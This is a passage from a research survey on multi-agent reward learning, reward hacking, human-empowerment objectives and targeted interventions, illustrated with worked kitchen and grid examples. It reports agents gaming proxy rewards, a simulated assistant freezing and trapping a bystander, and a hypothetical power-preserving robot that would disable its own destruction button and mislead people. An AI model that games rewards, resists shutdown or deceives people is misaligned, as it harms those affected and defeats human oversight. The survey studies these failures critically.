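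Comparisons can supply evidence that ordinary recordings lack. The two learners in Garrido-Merchán's game were stuck on a payoff of 4, and watching them could not show that switching together would bring 10. A person who compares a run with each payoff would pick the better one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or about 0.998. But somebody first has to produce the better run, for example in a simulator.

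Teams also create a credit problem, because a single answer covers several agents. Suppose three cooks contribute 2, 2 and 0 points in the first run, and 1, 0 and 2 in the second. The totals are 4 and 3, so a person prefers the first run with probability 0.73. An agent that learns to imitate the third cook from this answer moves towards the run in which that cook contributed nothing. The formula uses only the totals, so it gives the same probability however the points are divided among the cooks.

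*Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a label for each agent showing in which run that agent did better. The method uses these labels to imitate mainly the strong agents in the preferred run and to avoid mainly the behavior of the weak agents in the other. In a StarCraft battle with eight units on each side, it scored 15.0, compared with 7.4 and 10.3 for two methods that treat all agents alike. A standard method with access to the true reward scored 11.5 in this battle but did better than this method in several others.

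A script supplied the extra labels, based on the skill of the policy controlling each unit. People would often find these labels hard to give. In the kitchen where the ingredients must match, for example, nobody can say whether bringing tomatoes was good without knowing what the other cook brought.

The problem is worse when the person giving the labels is also on the team, because they are then judging their own actions too. In *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023) found that learning from simulated partners' comparisons worked best when the machine knew exactly what its partner would do, and far worse when it had to fill in the partner's actions at random. In a separate test with 20 people, only six took the bowl that a helper had passed to them, and two of those finished the task. All ten who fetched their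 own bowl finished. A label on a team's performance may therefore depend on how willing the person was to adapt.

### O-MAPL, step by step

The usual approach first learns a reward from comparisons and then trains the agents on it, so errors from the first stage carry over into the second. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, combine the stages. Like MAMQL and their own earlier method MIFQ, O-MAPL learns the long-run value Q of each joint action and the value V of each state, and these imply the reward. Training needs only a fixed set of recordings and comparisons, and repeats three updates:

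1. Each agent has a local function that values its own actions, and a mixing network adds these up with non-negative weights to give the team's Q. Adjust both so that the implied rewards add up to more in the preferred runs, according to the Bradley–Terry model. An extra term keeps the rewards from growing without limit.
2. Adjust the value of each state so that V(s) = (1/β) · ln Σ μ(a | s) · exp(β · Q(s, a)), where μ is how often the recorded team took each joint action. This is a soft version of the best available value, restricted to what the team actually did.
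3. Train each agent to imitate its recorded actions, with each moment weighted by exp(β · (Q − V)). With β = 1, a joint action worth 1 more than V gets a weight of 2.7, and one worth 1 less gets 0.37.

The third step gives every agent the same weight at a given moment, so a cook's mistake during an otherwise excellent team move counts as much as the teammates' good work. The method relies on many recordings to average out such mistakes. But Bui and colleagues prove that the separately trained policies together solve the team's imitation problem, provided the agents choose independently. They also prove that the first two updates have no false optimum where the local values could get stuck, as long as the mixing network only computes weighted sums.

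They tested O-MAPL on StarCraft battles with 2,000 comparisons per task. The table gives the percentage of battles won, averaged over the game's three factions:

| Method | 10 against 10, labels from a rule | 10 against 10, labels from GPT-4o | 20 against 20, labels from a rule | 20 against 20, labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-MAPL | 38.9 | 44.1 | 35.9 | 40.0 |
| Same, but local values simply added up | 35.3 | 41.5 | 33.7 | 36.6 |
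| Reward first, then policies | 31.5 | 38.1 | 17.7 | 28.5 |
| Imitating the preferred runs | 29.4 | 34.5 | 24.3 | 28.6 |

The two-stage approach fell behind most clearly in the larger battles. The learned mixing weights added only two to four percentage points, a much smaller effect than in MIFQ. In a second set of tests on simulated robots whose joints are controlled by different agents, O-MAPL led by 25% on one robot and by about 2% on the other two.

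The rule ranked the run from the better set of recordings higher, using sets labelled poor, medium or expert. GPT-4o compared descriptions of the units' health, positions and actions. Its labels led to more wins than the rule's, probably because they also distinguished between runs of similar overall quality. Bui and colleagues explain that no comparisons labelled by people existed for multi-agent learning.

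The same researchers then studied agents that learn while they play. In *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) prove that a learned reward has the same best policies as the true one if their totals differ by the same constant in every run. Learning converges to such a reward if there are enough varied runs and the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model.

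The second condition matters because the paper's basic procedure always prefers the run that scored higher. Bradley–Terry answers contain errors, and their frequency shows how much better one run is than another, whereas error-free labels show only the order. Labels from a person who always answers consistently would also lack this information, even if that person cared a great deal about some differences and hardly at all about others.

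### Comments instead of comparisons

A comparison contains little information, but a person watching a team can usually say what went wrong. In *M3HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pause training up to five times, show the person videos of the agents and ask for comments. GPT-4o identifies which agent each comment concerns and uses templates to turn the comment into a reward. For example, "the red chef needs to be responsible for getting the onion" becomes a penalty equal to the red chef's distance from the onion.

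Such a translation is also a proxy. The chef gets the highest value of this score by standing next to the onion or holding it, whether or not any cooking gets done. M3HF therefore mixes the new reward with the earlier ones, gives older comments less and less weight, and checks whether the agents' original task score improves. It raises the newest comment's weight if that score improves and lowers it otherwise.

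In the test kitchen, three agents had to make a salad and received points only when they delivered it. On one of the harder tasks, M3HF earned an average of 102.7. It earned 68.7 without the weight adjustment and 43.1 when comments came only at the start of training. When the researchers supplied false praise ("Nothing to improve"), the agents did only slightly worse than agents trained without comments. Wang and colleagues also prove that useless comments, however many there are, can lower the team's original score by at most a fixed amount.

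That protection is a drawback when a person's preference differs from the score. If someone asks for tomato soup in the kitchen where the tomatoes are far away, following the request will lower the score, so M3HF will treat the request as bad advice and reduce its weight. The method uses people's knowledge of how to play well, but assumes that the designer already knows what counts as good play.

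Some researchers replace the person's judgement with a formula. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) studied two agents that share an apple tree whose apples grow back faster when more remain. They ranked 500 random runs by how well the group coped with a sudden loss of apples, measured by consumption, remaining apples, inequality and waiting times. They inferred a reward from this ranking, using what they call preference-based IRL, and added it to each agent's own reward for eating.

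Agents trained with the best combination ate the last apple in only 13.2% of episodes and consumed more in total than agents trained in the usual ways. In a larger test with four agents, they ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 for agents rewarded only for eating. But some of the other inferred rewards led to high resilience scores because the agents hardly ate anything. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues caught this by also checking consumption before they chose a reward.

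| Study | What the agents learned from | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bui and colleagues, O-MAPL | Comparisons of runs | A rule or GPT-4o |
| Bui and colleagues, online version | Comparisons of runs | Episode scores or a language model |
| Kou and colleagues | Comparisons of runs and of single agents | A script |
| Bhambri and colleagues | Comparisons of runs | Simulated partners |
| Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues | A ranking of runs | A formula |
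| Wang and colleagues | Comments on videos | People |

Only one of the six studies used labels from people. In most of the others, the labels came from the score that the researchers later used to judge the agents, or from something close to it. These studies show that agents can recover a known score from comparisons, but a person's preferences may be less consistent and may concern things that no score measures.

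### How a better score can mean a worse outcome

Reward hacking occurs when an agent raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The one-onion soups and the uneaten apples are examples. Reward hacking can happen even if the proxy measures something the person wants.

For example, suppose a kitchen robot has ten minutes, and can spend each minute either making a soup or clearing space for the cook. The cook values both, but each additional soup or cleared minute matters less than the one before, so the true value is √soups + √minutes spent clearing. The proxy counts only soups:

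| Soups (the proxy) | Minutes spent clearing | True value to the cook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

A designer who tested only slow robots, which make up to five soups, would see the score and the cook's satisfaction rise together. But a more capable robot would maximize the score and leave the cook no better off than with no soup.

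*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as hackable if some change of policy raises the total proxy reward while lowering the total true reward. It shows that if an agent can choose any policy, including those that make some choices at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are trivial rewards, under which all policies are equally good.

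The reason is that a policy's total is a sum in which each reward is weighted by how often the agent earns it. Suppose a soup is really worth 2 and a minute of clearing 1, while the proxy gives 1 for a soup and nothing for clearing. An agent that gives up three minutes of clearing for one extra soup gains 1 point on the proxy and loses 1 in true value. A trade like this exists whenever the two rewards rank policies differently, and an agent that can freely vary the probabilities of its actions can make it.

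The theorem doesn't imply that training will find a harmful exchange, or that the best policy under the proxy is bad. It also concerns a single decision-maker, so it applies directly to a team only if one controller chooses for everybody. I take it mainly as a warning against trying to prove a proxy safe by showing it correlates with what people want.

### Reading the written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a faulty reward usually had something sensible in mind. *Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, treats the written reward as a clue to the true one. It assumes that the designer had a particular practice environment in view, and was exponentially more likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour there:

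P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · true value of the resulting behaviour in practice).

The designer chooses among rewards as the cook in the earlier example chose between tomatoes and onions, and Bayes' rule again gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose a designer writes a reward with no penalty for blocking the other cook. The true penalty is either 0 or 5 points, and the robot initially considers both equally likely. If the cooks in the practice kitchen had separate aisles, neither could block the other, so a reward with a penalty would have led to the same behaviour as one without. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence about the true one, and the robot's probability that blocking is harmless stays at 0.5.

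In a different practice kitchen, blocking the other cook is a shortcut that gains 1 point. Suppose β = 1. If blocking is harmless, leaving out the penalty for it leads to behaviour worth 1 and including the penalty leads to behaviour worth 0, so the designer leaves it out with probability 0.73. If blocking does 5 points of harm, leaving out the penalty leads to behaviour worth −4, and the designer leaves it out with probability only 0.02. The missing penalty now makes it 98% likely that blocking is harmless.

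In a real kitchen, the robot then finds a shortcut worth 1 point. In the first case it expects to lose 2.5 points on average by blocking, so it should stay out of the way. In the second it expects to lose only 0.12 points, so it should take the shortcut. A robot that maximised the written reward would take the shortcut in both cases. The 2017 paper tested this idea with a designer whose practice map contained no lava. Combined with cautious planning, the method made a robot much less likely to cross lava that appeared later.

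Inverse reward design connects the proxy approach to IRL by treating the written reward as evidence, which a robot can combine with any other evidence. Jeon and colleagues' framework handles all of this evidence with the same formula. In the first case above, suppose the robot also shows the cook two runs, one with the shortcut and one without, and the cook prefers the one without. The probability of that answer is 0.27 if blocking is harmless and 0.98 if it lowers the reward by 5, so the robot's belief that blocking is harmful rises from 0.5 to 0.79.

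In a team, the robot also has to know which partners and which training method the designer expected, because the same written reward can lead to very different behaviour. The bonuses built into Overcooked produced about three correct soups per episode when the cooks shared them and almost none when each cook kept its own. A robot that assumed the wrong arrangement would misjudge the designer's goal.

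## Using human empowerment as a stand-in for preferences

A robot can sometimes help a person without knowing what they want. If boxes block a hallway, clearing them helps wherever the person is going. Empowerment turns this idea into a score that a robot can maximise.

### Influence in bits

The measure goes back to work by Alexander Klyubin and colleagues in 2005. It is the mutual information between a person's action A and the state S′ that follows:

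I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

H(S′) is the uncertainty about where the person ends up, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know their action. Suppose a person is equally likely to walk into any of four rooms. The uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and knowing which way they walked removes all of it, so their empowerment is 2 bits. If a robot opens a door to four more rooms, their empowerment rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the robot instead carried the person to one of the eight rooms at random, the uncertainty would still be 3 bits, but the person's action would have no effect on which room they ended up in, so their empowerment would be 0.

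The original definition uses the action probabilities that maximise the mutual information, so it measures what a person could do. Effective empowerment, a later variant, uses the person's actual behaviour. If the person ignores the new door and keeps choosing among the four old rooms, their empowerment is 3 bits but their effective empowerment is still 2. Someone who always goes to the same room has an effective empowerment of 0, however many doors are open.

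### The first tests

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to maximise an ordinary reward, such as one for avoiding collisions, plus a multiple of the person's empowerment. In their first test, a simulated person on a grid wants to reach a particular square, but heavy blocks stand in the way and only the robot can move them. The robot estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes. Other robots inferred the goal from the person's moves. The table shows the results when blocks surrounded the person on all four sides:

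| Robot | Person reached the goal | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it from all squares | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Inference was faster when the list of goals was short and correct. With a long or wrong list, the robot sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, the robot learned nothing more, and neither moved again. A robot maximising empowerment would have moved the block away because it limited where the person could go. The failure is also partly due to this particular inference method, since a better one might have treated the waiting as evidence of the person's goal.

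Counting outcomes was too slow for a test with real people, so Du and colleagues replaced it with the variance of the final positions in ten random simulated runs. This is a crude substitute. In a corridor of nine rooms, a person who can reach every room has more empowerment than one who can reach only the two end rooms (3.2 bits versus 1 bit), but a lower variance (6.7 versus 16).

The variance bonus still helped when twenty people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that could not see the landing site. They succeeded 17% of the time when the copilot's reward covered only the game, and 33% of the time when it also included the bonus. Participants said the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They also reported more control, but that difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

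The copilot earned reward for landings in both conditions, so the study shows the benefit of adding empowerment to a task reward, not of replacing the task reward with empowerment. When the empowerment bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because landing rules out almost every other option. Cooking has the same problem, since an onion in the pot can no longer go in a salad.

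### Learning to estimate empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced random simulations with an estimate learned from experience. Their method, ESR, trains three neural networks, each of which outputs a list of numbers:

- φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) describes the current state and the actions of the robot and the person.
- φ′(s, aᴿ) leaves out the person's action.
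- ψ(g) describes a later state g, drawn from a random number of steps ahead.

The networks learn to match each situation with the future that followed it and to reject futures from other situations. After training, the product φ · ψ indicates how much more likely g is in this situation than in general, and φ′ · ψ does the same without using the person's action. Subtracting one from the other gives the robot's reward:

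r = (φ − φ′) · ψ(g) ≈ log [P(g | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / P(g | s, aᴿ)],

up to a constant that doesn't affect the best policy. In the four-room example, a room has a probability of 1/4 before we know which way the person walked and 1 afterwards. The reward is therefore log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the same as before. The robot uses reinforcement learning to maximise the discounted total, so it will fetch a key now if that gives the person more influence later. A version that considered only the current step did much worse.

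Myers and colleagues also prove a link to what the person wants:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J.

E is the person's total effective empowerment, β is their rationality, e is about 2.72, and J is their average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The inequality means that the average reward is at least (e/β)√E, so quadrupling empowerment doubles this minimum. The theorem assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, can eventually reach every state, and is equally likely to have any reward function. It also needs a discount factor close to 1.

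The guarantee is an average over everything a person might want. A robot could raise a cook's empowerment by opening two broom cupboards while locking the one room the cook needs. The theorem also leaves out many irreversible choices. Since J is at most 1, E is at most (β/e)², or about 0.2 bits when β = 1, but a choice between four rooms is worth 2 bits. The proof assumes that the effect of any one move eventually fades, which isn't true if the doors lock behind the person.

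In the grid test with two blocks, ESR did about as well as AvE but learned more slowly. With five to ten blocks it did far better, and AvE did worse than a robot acting at random. Myers and colleagues then tested the robots in Overcooked with a simulated partner that imitated human players:

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
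| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

These scores are mainly of historical interest as a comparison with inference, because the baseline used IQ-Learn, the single-agent method that MAMQL later improved on, and failed to beat the random robot in two of the three kitchens. The comparison shows that empowerment can beat a poor estimate of the reward. No real people took part, and the robot had to observe every action its partner took.

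### Empowering programmers

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code. Such assistants often write too much, and the programmer then has to repair a wrong assumption in the middle of a long suggestion. The method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make:

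1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate how likely each following piece of text is.
3. Find the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to produce that continuation and then stop.

For example, suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.8. The first three have a combined probability of 0.81, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.32, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

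The reasoning is that a programmer has little influence on the program while typing predictable text. But unpredictability only sets an upper limit on influence. For example, a variable name may be hard to guess and still not affect what the program does. The method also relies on a kind of inference, since it predicts what the programmer will type next, though not why.

A second language model simulated the programmer on 554 competition problems. Assistants trained with Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained to copy the next stretch of code. The model that simulated the programmer also wrote the programs used for training, which may have made prediction easier, but Empower also led to more solved problems than the baselines when a different model simulated the programmer.

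Eighteen people then used Empower and an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion, without knowing which was which. Of these, 78% said they would rather use Empower. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. Empower's suggestions were about half as long, and it made fewer of them, about 208 per person compared with 333. Each person therefore accepted roughly 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained assistant. Most people preferred the assistant that interrupted them less, but the main results don't show whether it helped them solve more problems.

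### When helping one person limits another

All these assistants serve one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. In their simulated 5×5 grid, a user and a bystander walk to changing goals while an assistant moves boxes to help the user. They measured the bystander's empowerment over the next three moves, added it up over each run, and compared the total with the total when the assistant acted at random.

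They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

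The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues call the second objective goal inference, but they state in their appendix that this assistant observes the user's goal, so wrong guesses about the goal don't explain its harmful behaviour. This assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander came near the user. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do so, probably because its estimate was already based on the assumption that the bystander would move at random.

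Other harms came from the assistant's indifference to the bystander. One assistant pushed a box towards the bystander's goal, could not pull it back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The percentages show how many layouts led to harm, not how severe it was, and a crowded 5×5 grid makes conflict likely. Still, the assistants did harm without any incentive to hurt the bystander.

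One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander. The bystander's influence rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

### Adding up power across people

A simple sum also ignores how power is distributed. If a robot rearranges a building so that one person goes from 2 bits to 3 and another from 2 to 1, the total is still 4. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed an objective that counts this as a loss. They developed it further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which derives most of the formulas from explicit principles.

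They start with goals instead of information. For each goal g that a person might have, C(g) is the probability that they would reach it if they tried, discounted for delay. The person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, four rooms that a person can certainly reach are worth log₂ 4 = 2 bits, as before. Eight rooms that they can each reach only half the time are worth log₂(8 × 0.25) = 1 bit.

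The power of a group is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over its members and ξ sets how strongly the robot avoids inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a group power of 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, it falls to 0.68. The robot then applies similar formulas to avoid sacrificing power at one time for power at another, or certain power for a gamble.

The 2025 paper sets ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. If two people have 1 bit each, nothing the robot gives one of them can make up for taking the other's last bit. In a larger group this protection fails, because taking one person's last bit can be worthwhile if two others gain enough. Protecting one person against the interests of a thousand others requires a ξ of about 10, so a designer would have to decide in advance how large a majority may override one person.

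The objective leads to some sensible behaviour that information-based empowerment does not. A robot maximising information-based empowerment would offer as many options as possible, even though people make more mistakes when the list is long. Heitzig and Potham calculate that their robot would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, or 19 for a person with β = 3 when ζ = 2. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time, their robot would ask for confirmation once before doing something irreversible.

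Some other predictions are less welcome. The robot would usually let people pause it, but would probably disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as the objective measures it. I find this unconvincing because it assumes the measure is right.

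The experimental evidence is limited. In a small simulated world, a robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside for a person whose goal it did not know. Because only one person was present, the experiment could not test how the robot shares power among several people.

### Influence over the wrong things

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how the two kinds of measure are related. The link is goal revelation, which is how much an observer of the outcome would learn about the goal the person was pursuing. They prove that

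B ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment,

where B is a minimum that rises with the person's ability to reach their goals. People who reliably get what they want must therefore have influence. But people with a lot of influence may get nothing they want.

In one example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. The robot can let them pursue their goals, or give them a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. On the board, they can flip one switch or none at each move, which gives 8³ histories and 9 bits of empowerment. Pursuing the goals allows only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment in the original sense would choose the board. A robot that maximises effective empowerment would avoid this mistake if the person ignored the switches, but not if the person played with them out of boredom.

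In another example, a person presses one of two buttons and gets the result they want 90% of the time. If someone swaps the wires and the person doesn't notice, they never get it. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits in both cases, because the outcome shows equally well what the person wanted.

Each example breaks an assumption of the theorem of Myers and colleagues, so neither contradicts it. The switches matter only if people care about every state equally, and a Boltzmann-rational person would know about the swapped wires. Real people care about relatively few things and often misunderstand the machines they use.

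The measures also diverge in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the person knew how the controls worked. Empowerment and goal revelation tended to rise together, but the same state scored highest on both only 58% of the time.

### When to prefer it to inference

Suppose a person stands before eight locked doors and wants to go through one of them. The robot can unlock a single door in one minute or all eight in three. If it guesses first and unlocks all the doors after a wrong guess, the person waits 1 + 3(1 − p) minutes on average, where p is the probability that the guess is right. Guessing first is faster on average when p is above 1/3. With no evidence, p is 1/8, so the robot should unlock all eight. If the person's behaviour makes one door 90% likely, guessing takes 1.3 minutes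 on average. If a wrong guess also took five minutes to undo, guessing would be faster only when p is above 3/4.

Empowerment should therefore do better when a person could have many goals, the robot has seen little of their behaviour, and wrong guesses are harmful. The grid results of Du and colleagues fit this pattern. Inference should do better when the goal is clear from a few actions, or when reaching it means giving up other options. For instance, Myers and colleagues point out that having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of holiday, and an assistant should not hinder them for that reason.

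A robot can change its approach as it learns about a person. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each possible goal by its current probability when calculating the person's power. A robot that knew nothing about the person would start by keeping all the doors usable, then concentrate on one as evidence grew that it was the person's goal.

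## Using interventions: guiding one agent and human takeover

A robot that maximises empowerment leaves the choice of goal to the person. Interventions change a team's behaviour more directly, and there are two main kinds. A targeted intervention steers the team through one agent, and the designer must already know which outcome the team should reach and how to measure it. A human takeover does not require anyone to describe the goal, but a person has to keep watching the agent, notice mistakes in time and be able to do the task with the agent's controls.

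### Mapping who depends on whom

Guiding every member of a team is often impractical. At a busy junction, nobody can send suitable instructions to all the cars at once, but telling one car to slow down may be enough for the others to coordinate on their own. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a method for cooperative teams.

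They analyse teams with multi-agent influence diagrams, which Daphne Koller and Brian Milch set out in 2003. In one standard example, Alice wants to build a patio with a sea view, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's garden blocks the view. She can secretly poison the tree. Bob doesn't know whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it looks ill and can pay for a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether the doctor came but not how healthy the tree is.

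The diagram has a decision node for each of these three choices, chance nodes for things nobody chooses, such as the tree's health, and utility nodes for what Alice and Bob gain or lose. An arrow into a decision shows what the person knows when making it. So an arrow runs from Bob's choice about the doctor to Alice's choice about the patio, but none from the poisoning to Bob's choice.

A relevance graph keeps only the decisions. It has an arrow from X to Y if whoever makes decision Y needs to know the rule behind X. Alice's decision about the patio depends on Bob's rule for calling the doctor. If he calls only when the tree is nearly dead, a visit suggests that the tree will die and her view will improve. If he calls at the first yellow leaf, she learns little from a visit. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's plans because he can see the tree. One can therefore work out Bob's best rule first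 and then Alice's.

In the matching kitchen, however, the arrows run in both directions, so there is no natural place to start. Liu and colleagues point out that agents that learn separately are not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium here. One remedy is to train the agents together and treat their choices as a single joint decision, and another is to guide just one agent.

### Choosing an equilibrium through one agent

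Suppose two companies share a warehouse, and each can organise its robots to save space or to move goods quickly. Liu and colleagues give these payoffs (company A's comes first):

| | B saves space | B prioritises speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A saves space** | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| **A prioritises speed** | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both companies to save space, and also for both to prioritise speed. Companies that start out prioritising speed may therefore keep doing so and get 5 each instead of 9. If a designer gives A a bonus of 2.5 for saving space, then when B prioritises speed, A gets 5.5 for saving space and 5 for speed. A should now save space whatever B does, and B's best reply is to save space too. Once both save space, the designer can withdraw the bonus, because neither company gains by switching back.

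With the bonus, A also no longer needs to know B's plan, which removes the circular dependence. A bonus of 1 would not have this effect. So whether guidance makes the problem easier to solve depends on the payoffs as well as the arrows in the diagram.

A pre-strategy intervention adds an extra decision just before the targeted agent's own. A rule called the pre-policy combines what the agent knows with a signal about the desired outcome and produces guidance for the agent, called the pre-strategy σ. Its causal effect is

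P(U = u* | do(σ)) − P(U = u*).

U is the team's total utility, which includes the task and the desired outcome, and u* is its best value. The "do" means the designer imposes the guidance from outside. Each probability is an average over the equilibria the team might settle on. If the two companies settle on each equilibrium half the time when left alone, but always save space when the bonus is in place, the bonus's causal effect is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

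Liu and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, one intervention has the largest possible causal effect. But that effect may be zero, since doing nothing counts as an intervention, and they don't prove that training will find that intervention.

### The module inside the targeted agent

The software version is simpler than the theory. The researchers write a bonus that measures the desired outcome and add it to the targeted agent's reward. They also give this agent a small neural network, the pre-policy module. At each step:

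1. The agent's ordinary network processes what it observes.
2. A second network represents how the objects and agents it observes relate to one another.
3. The pre-policy module reads the same observation and the latest bonus, and outputs a list of numbers as guidance.
4. The agent uses all three outputs to choose an action.

Training adjusts all these parts together to maximise the task reward plus a weighted bonus. The other agents receive only the task reward and must adapt to the targeted agent's behaviour. Training doesn't estimate the causal effect separately. It also updates all the agents together. The relevance graph suggests updating the targeted agent first and its teammates afterwards, but Liu and colleagues leave that for future work.

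### Tests with landmarks and cards

Liu and colleagues ran each test with five random seeds. One test used the three-landmark navigation task on which Yu and colleagues had tried MA-AIRL. The targeted agent earned a bonus for staying close to a particular landmark or, in a second version, to the landmark farthest from its teammates.

The other main test was Hanabi, a card game in which two players build five coloured piles in order from 1 to 5. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and hints are limited. Each colour has only one 5, so a player who unknowingly discards it makes a perfect score impossible. Human players therefore use conventions such as "5 Save", which prioritises hints about a partner's 5s. The researchers subtracted a point from the targeted agent's bonus whenever its partner held a 5 they had received no hint about and the agent gave a hint that revealed neither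 that card's number nor its colour.

The results are learning curves without a table of final scores, so they show the direction of each difference better than its size:

| Guided agent compared with | Task score | Desired outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The same learning algorithm without guidance | Mostly higher, but often similar if the unguided agents share one network | Mostly higher |
| The bonus without the module | Higher | Similar |
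| The module and bonus for every agent | Similar | Higher per guided agent |
| Two methods that give every agent extra rewards for the task alone | Higher | Not part of the comparison |

In the ablation in the second row, both versions learned the convention, so the handwritten bonus was enough to produce the desired behaviour. The module helped the agent keep playing the game well while following the convention. With the module, agents that learned separately did about as well as agents trained together, as the relevance graphs had suggested. In a four-player version of Hanabi, guiding one agent also gave clearly higher scores than guiding all four.

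Liu and colleagues take the high bonus score in Hanabi as strong evidence that the team reached the equilibrium with the convention. But an agent could get a perfect bonus score by never giving hints, since playing and discarding cards carry no penalty. This probably isn't the full explanation, because the game scores were good and a team without hints would play badly. The comparison with guiding every agent also averages the bonus over guided agents only, so it doesn't show whether an unguided partner adopts the convention.

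Guidance can help even if the desired outcome is arbitrary. In the navigation task, no fixed landmark is better for the targeted agent than another, but the other agents can coordinate more easily with one that reliably goes to the same landmark. The choice of agent matters too. In a team with one fast agent and two slower ones, guiding a slow agent improved the final score slightly more than guiding the fast one, probably because the two slow agents had the most trouble coordinating. The targeted agent was chosen by hand in every test.

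The method is also sensitive to errors that were absent from training. Liu and colleagues added errors to the players' beliefs about the cards. The guided team usually kept its advantage with errors in both training and testing. When errors a tenth as large appeared only in testing, the team no longer had a clear advantage in either the game or the convention.

### Steering is not finding out what people want

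Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the designer must know the structure of the diagram, which may be hard to specify for a real team. The desired outcome also must not conflict with the task, which excludes someone who would accept a lower Hanabi score for a more relaxed game. The study had no human participants, and none of its baselines used IRL, so it doesn't show whether guidance works better than inferring rewards.

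More fundamentally, the method steers a team toward a given outcome but doesn't determine what people want. The researchers decided that "5 Save" was worth learning and wrote a reward for it. The same technique would work for a bad target. In the warehouse, a bonus of more than 3 for speed would lead A to abandon the better equilibrium. B would follow, and their ordinary payoffs would fall from 9 each to 5 each.

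The two reliable cooks keep bringing tomatoes although both prefer onion soup. Somebody who knew their preferences could give one cook a bonus of 2 for bringing onions. With β = 5, this cook would bring onions more than 99% of the time, the other would do best to follow, and the bonus could end. But somebody who judged only by the recordings might reward tomatoes and strengthen the habit neither cook likes.

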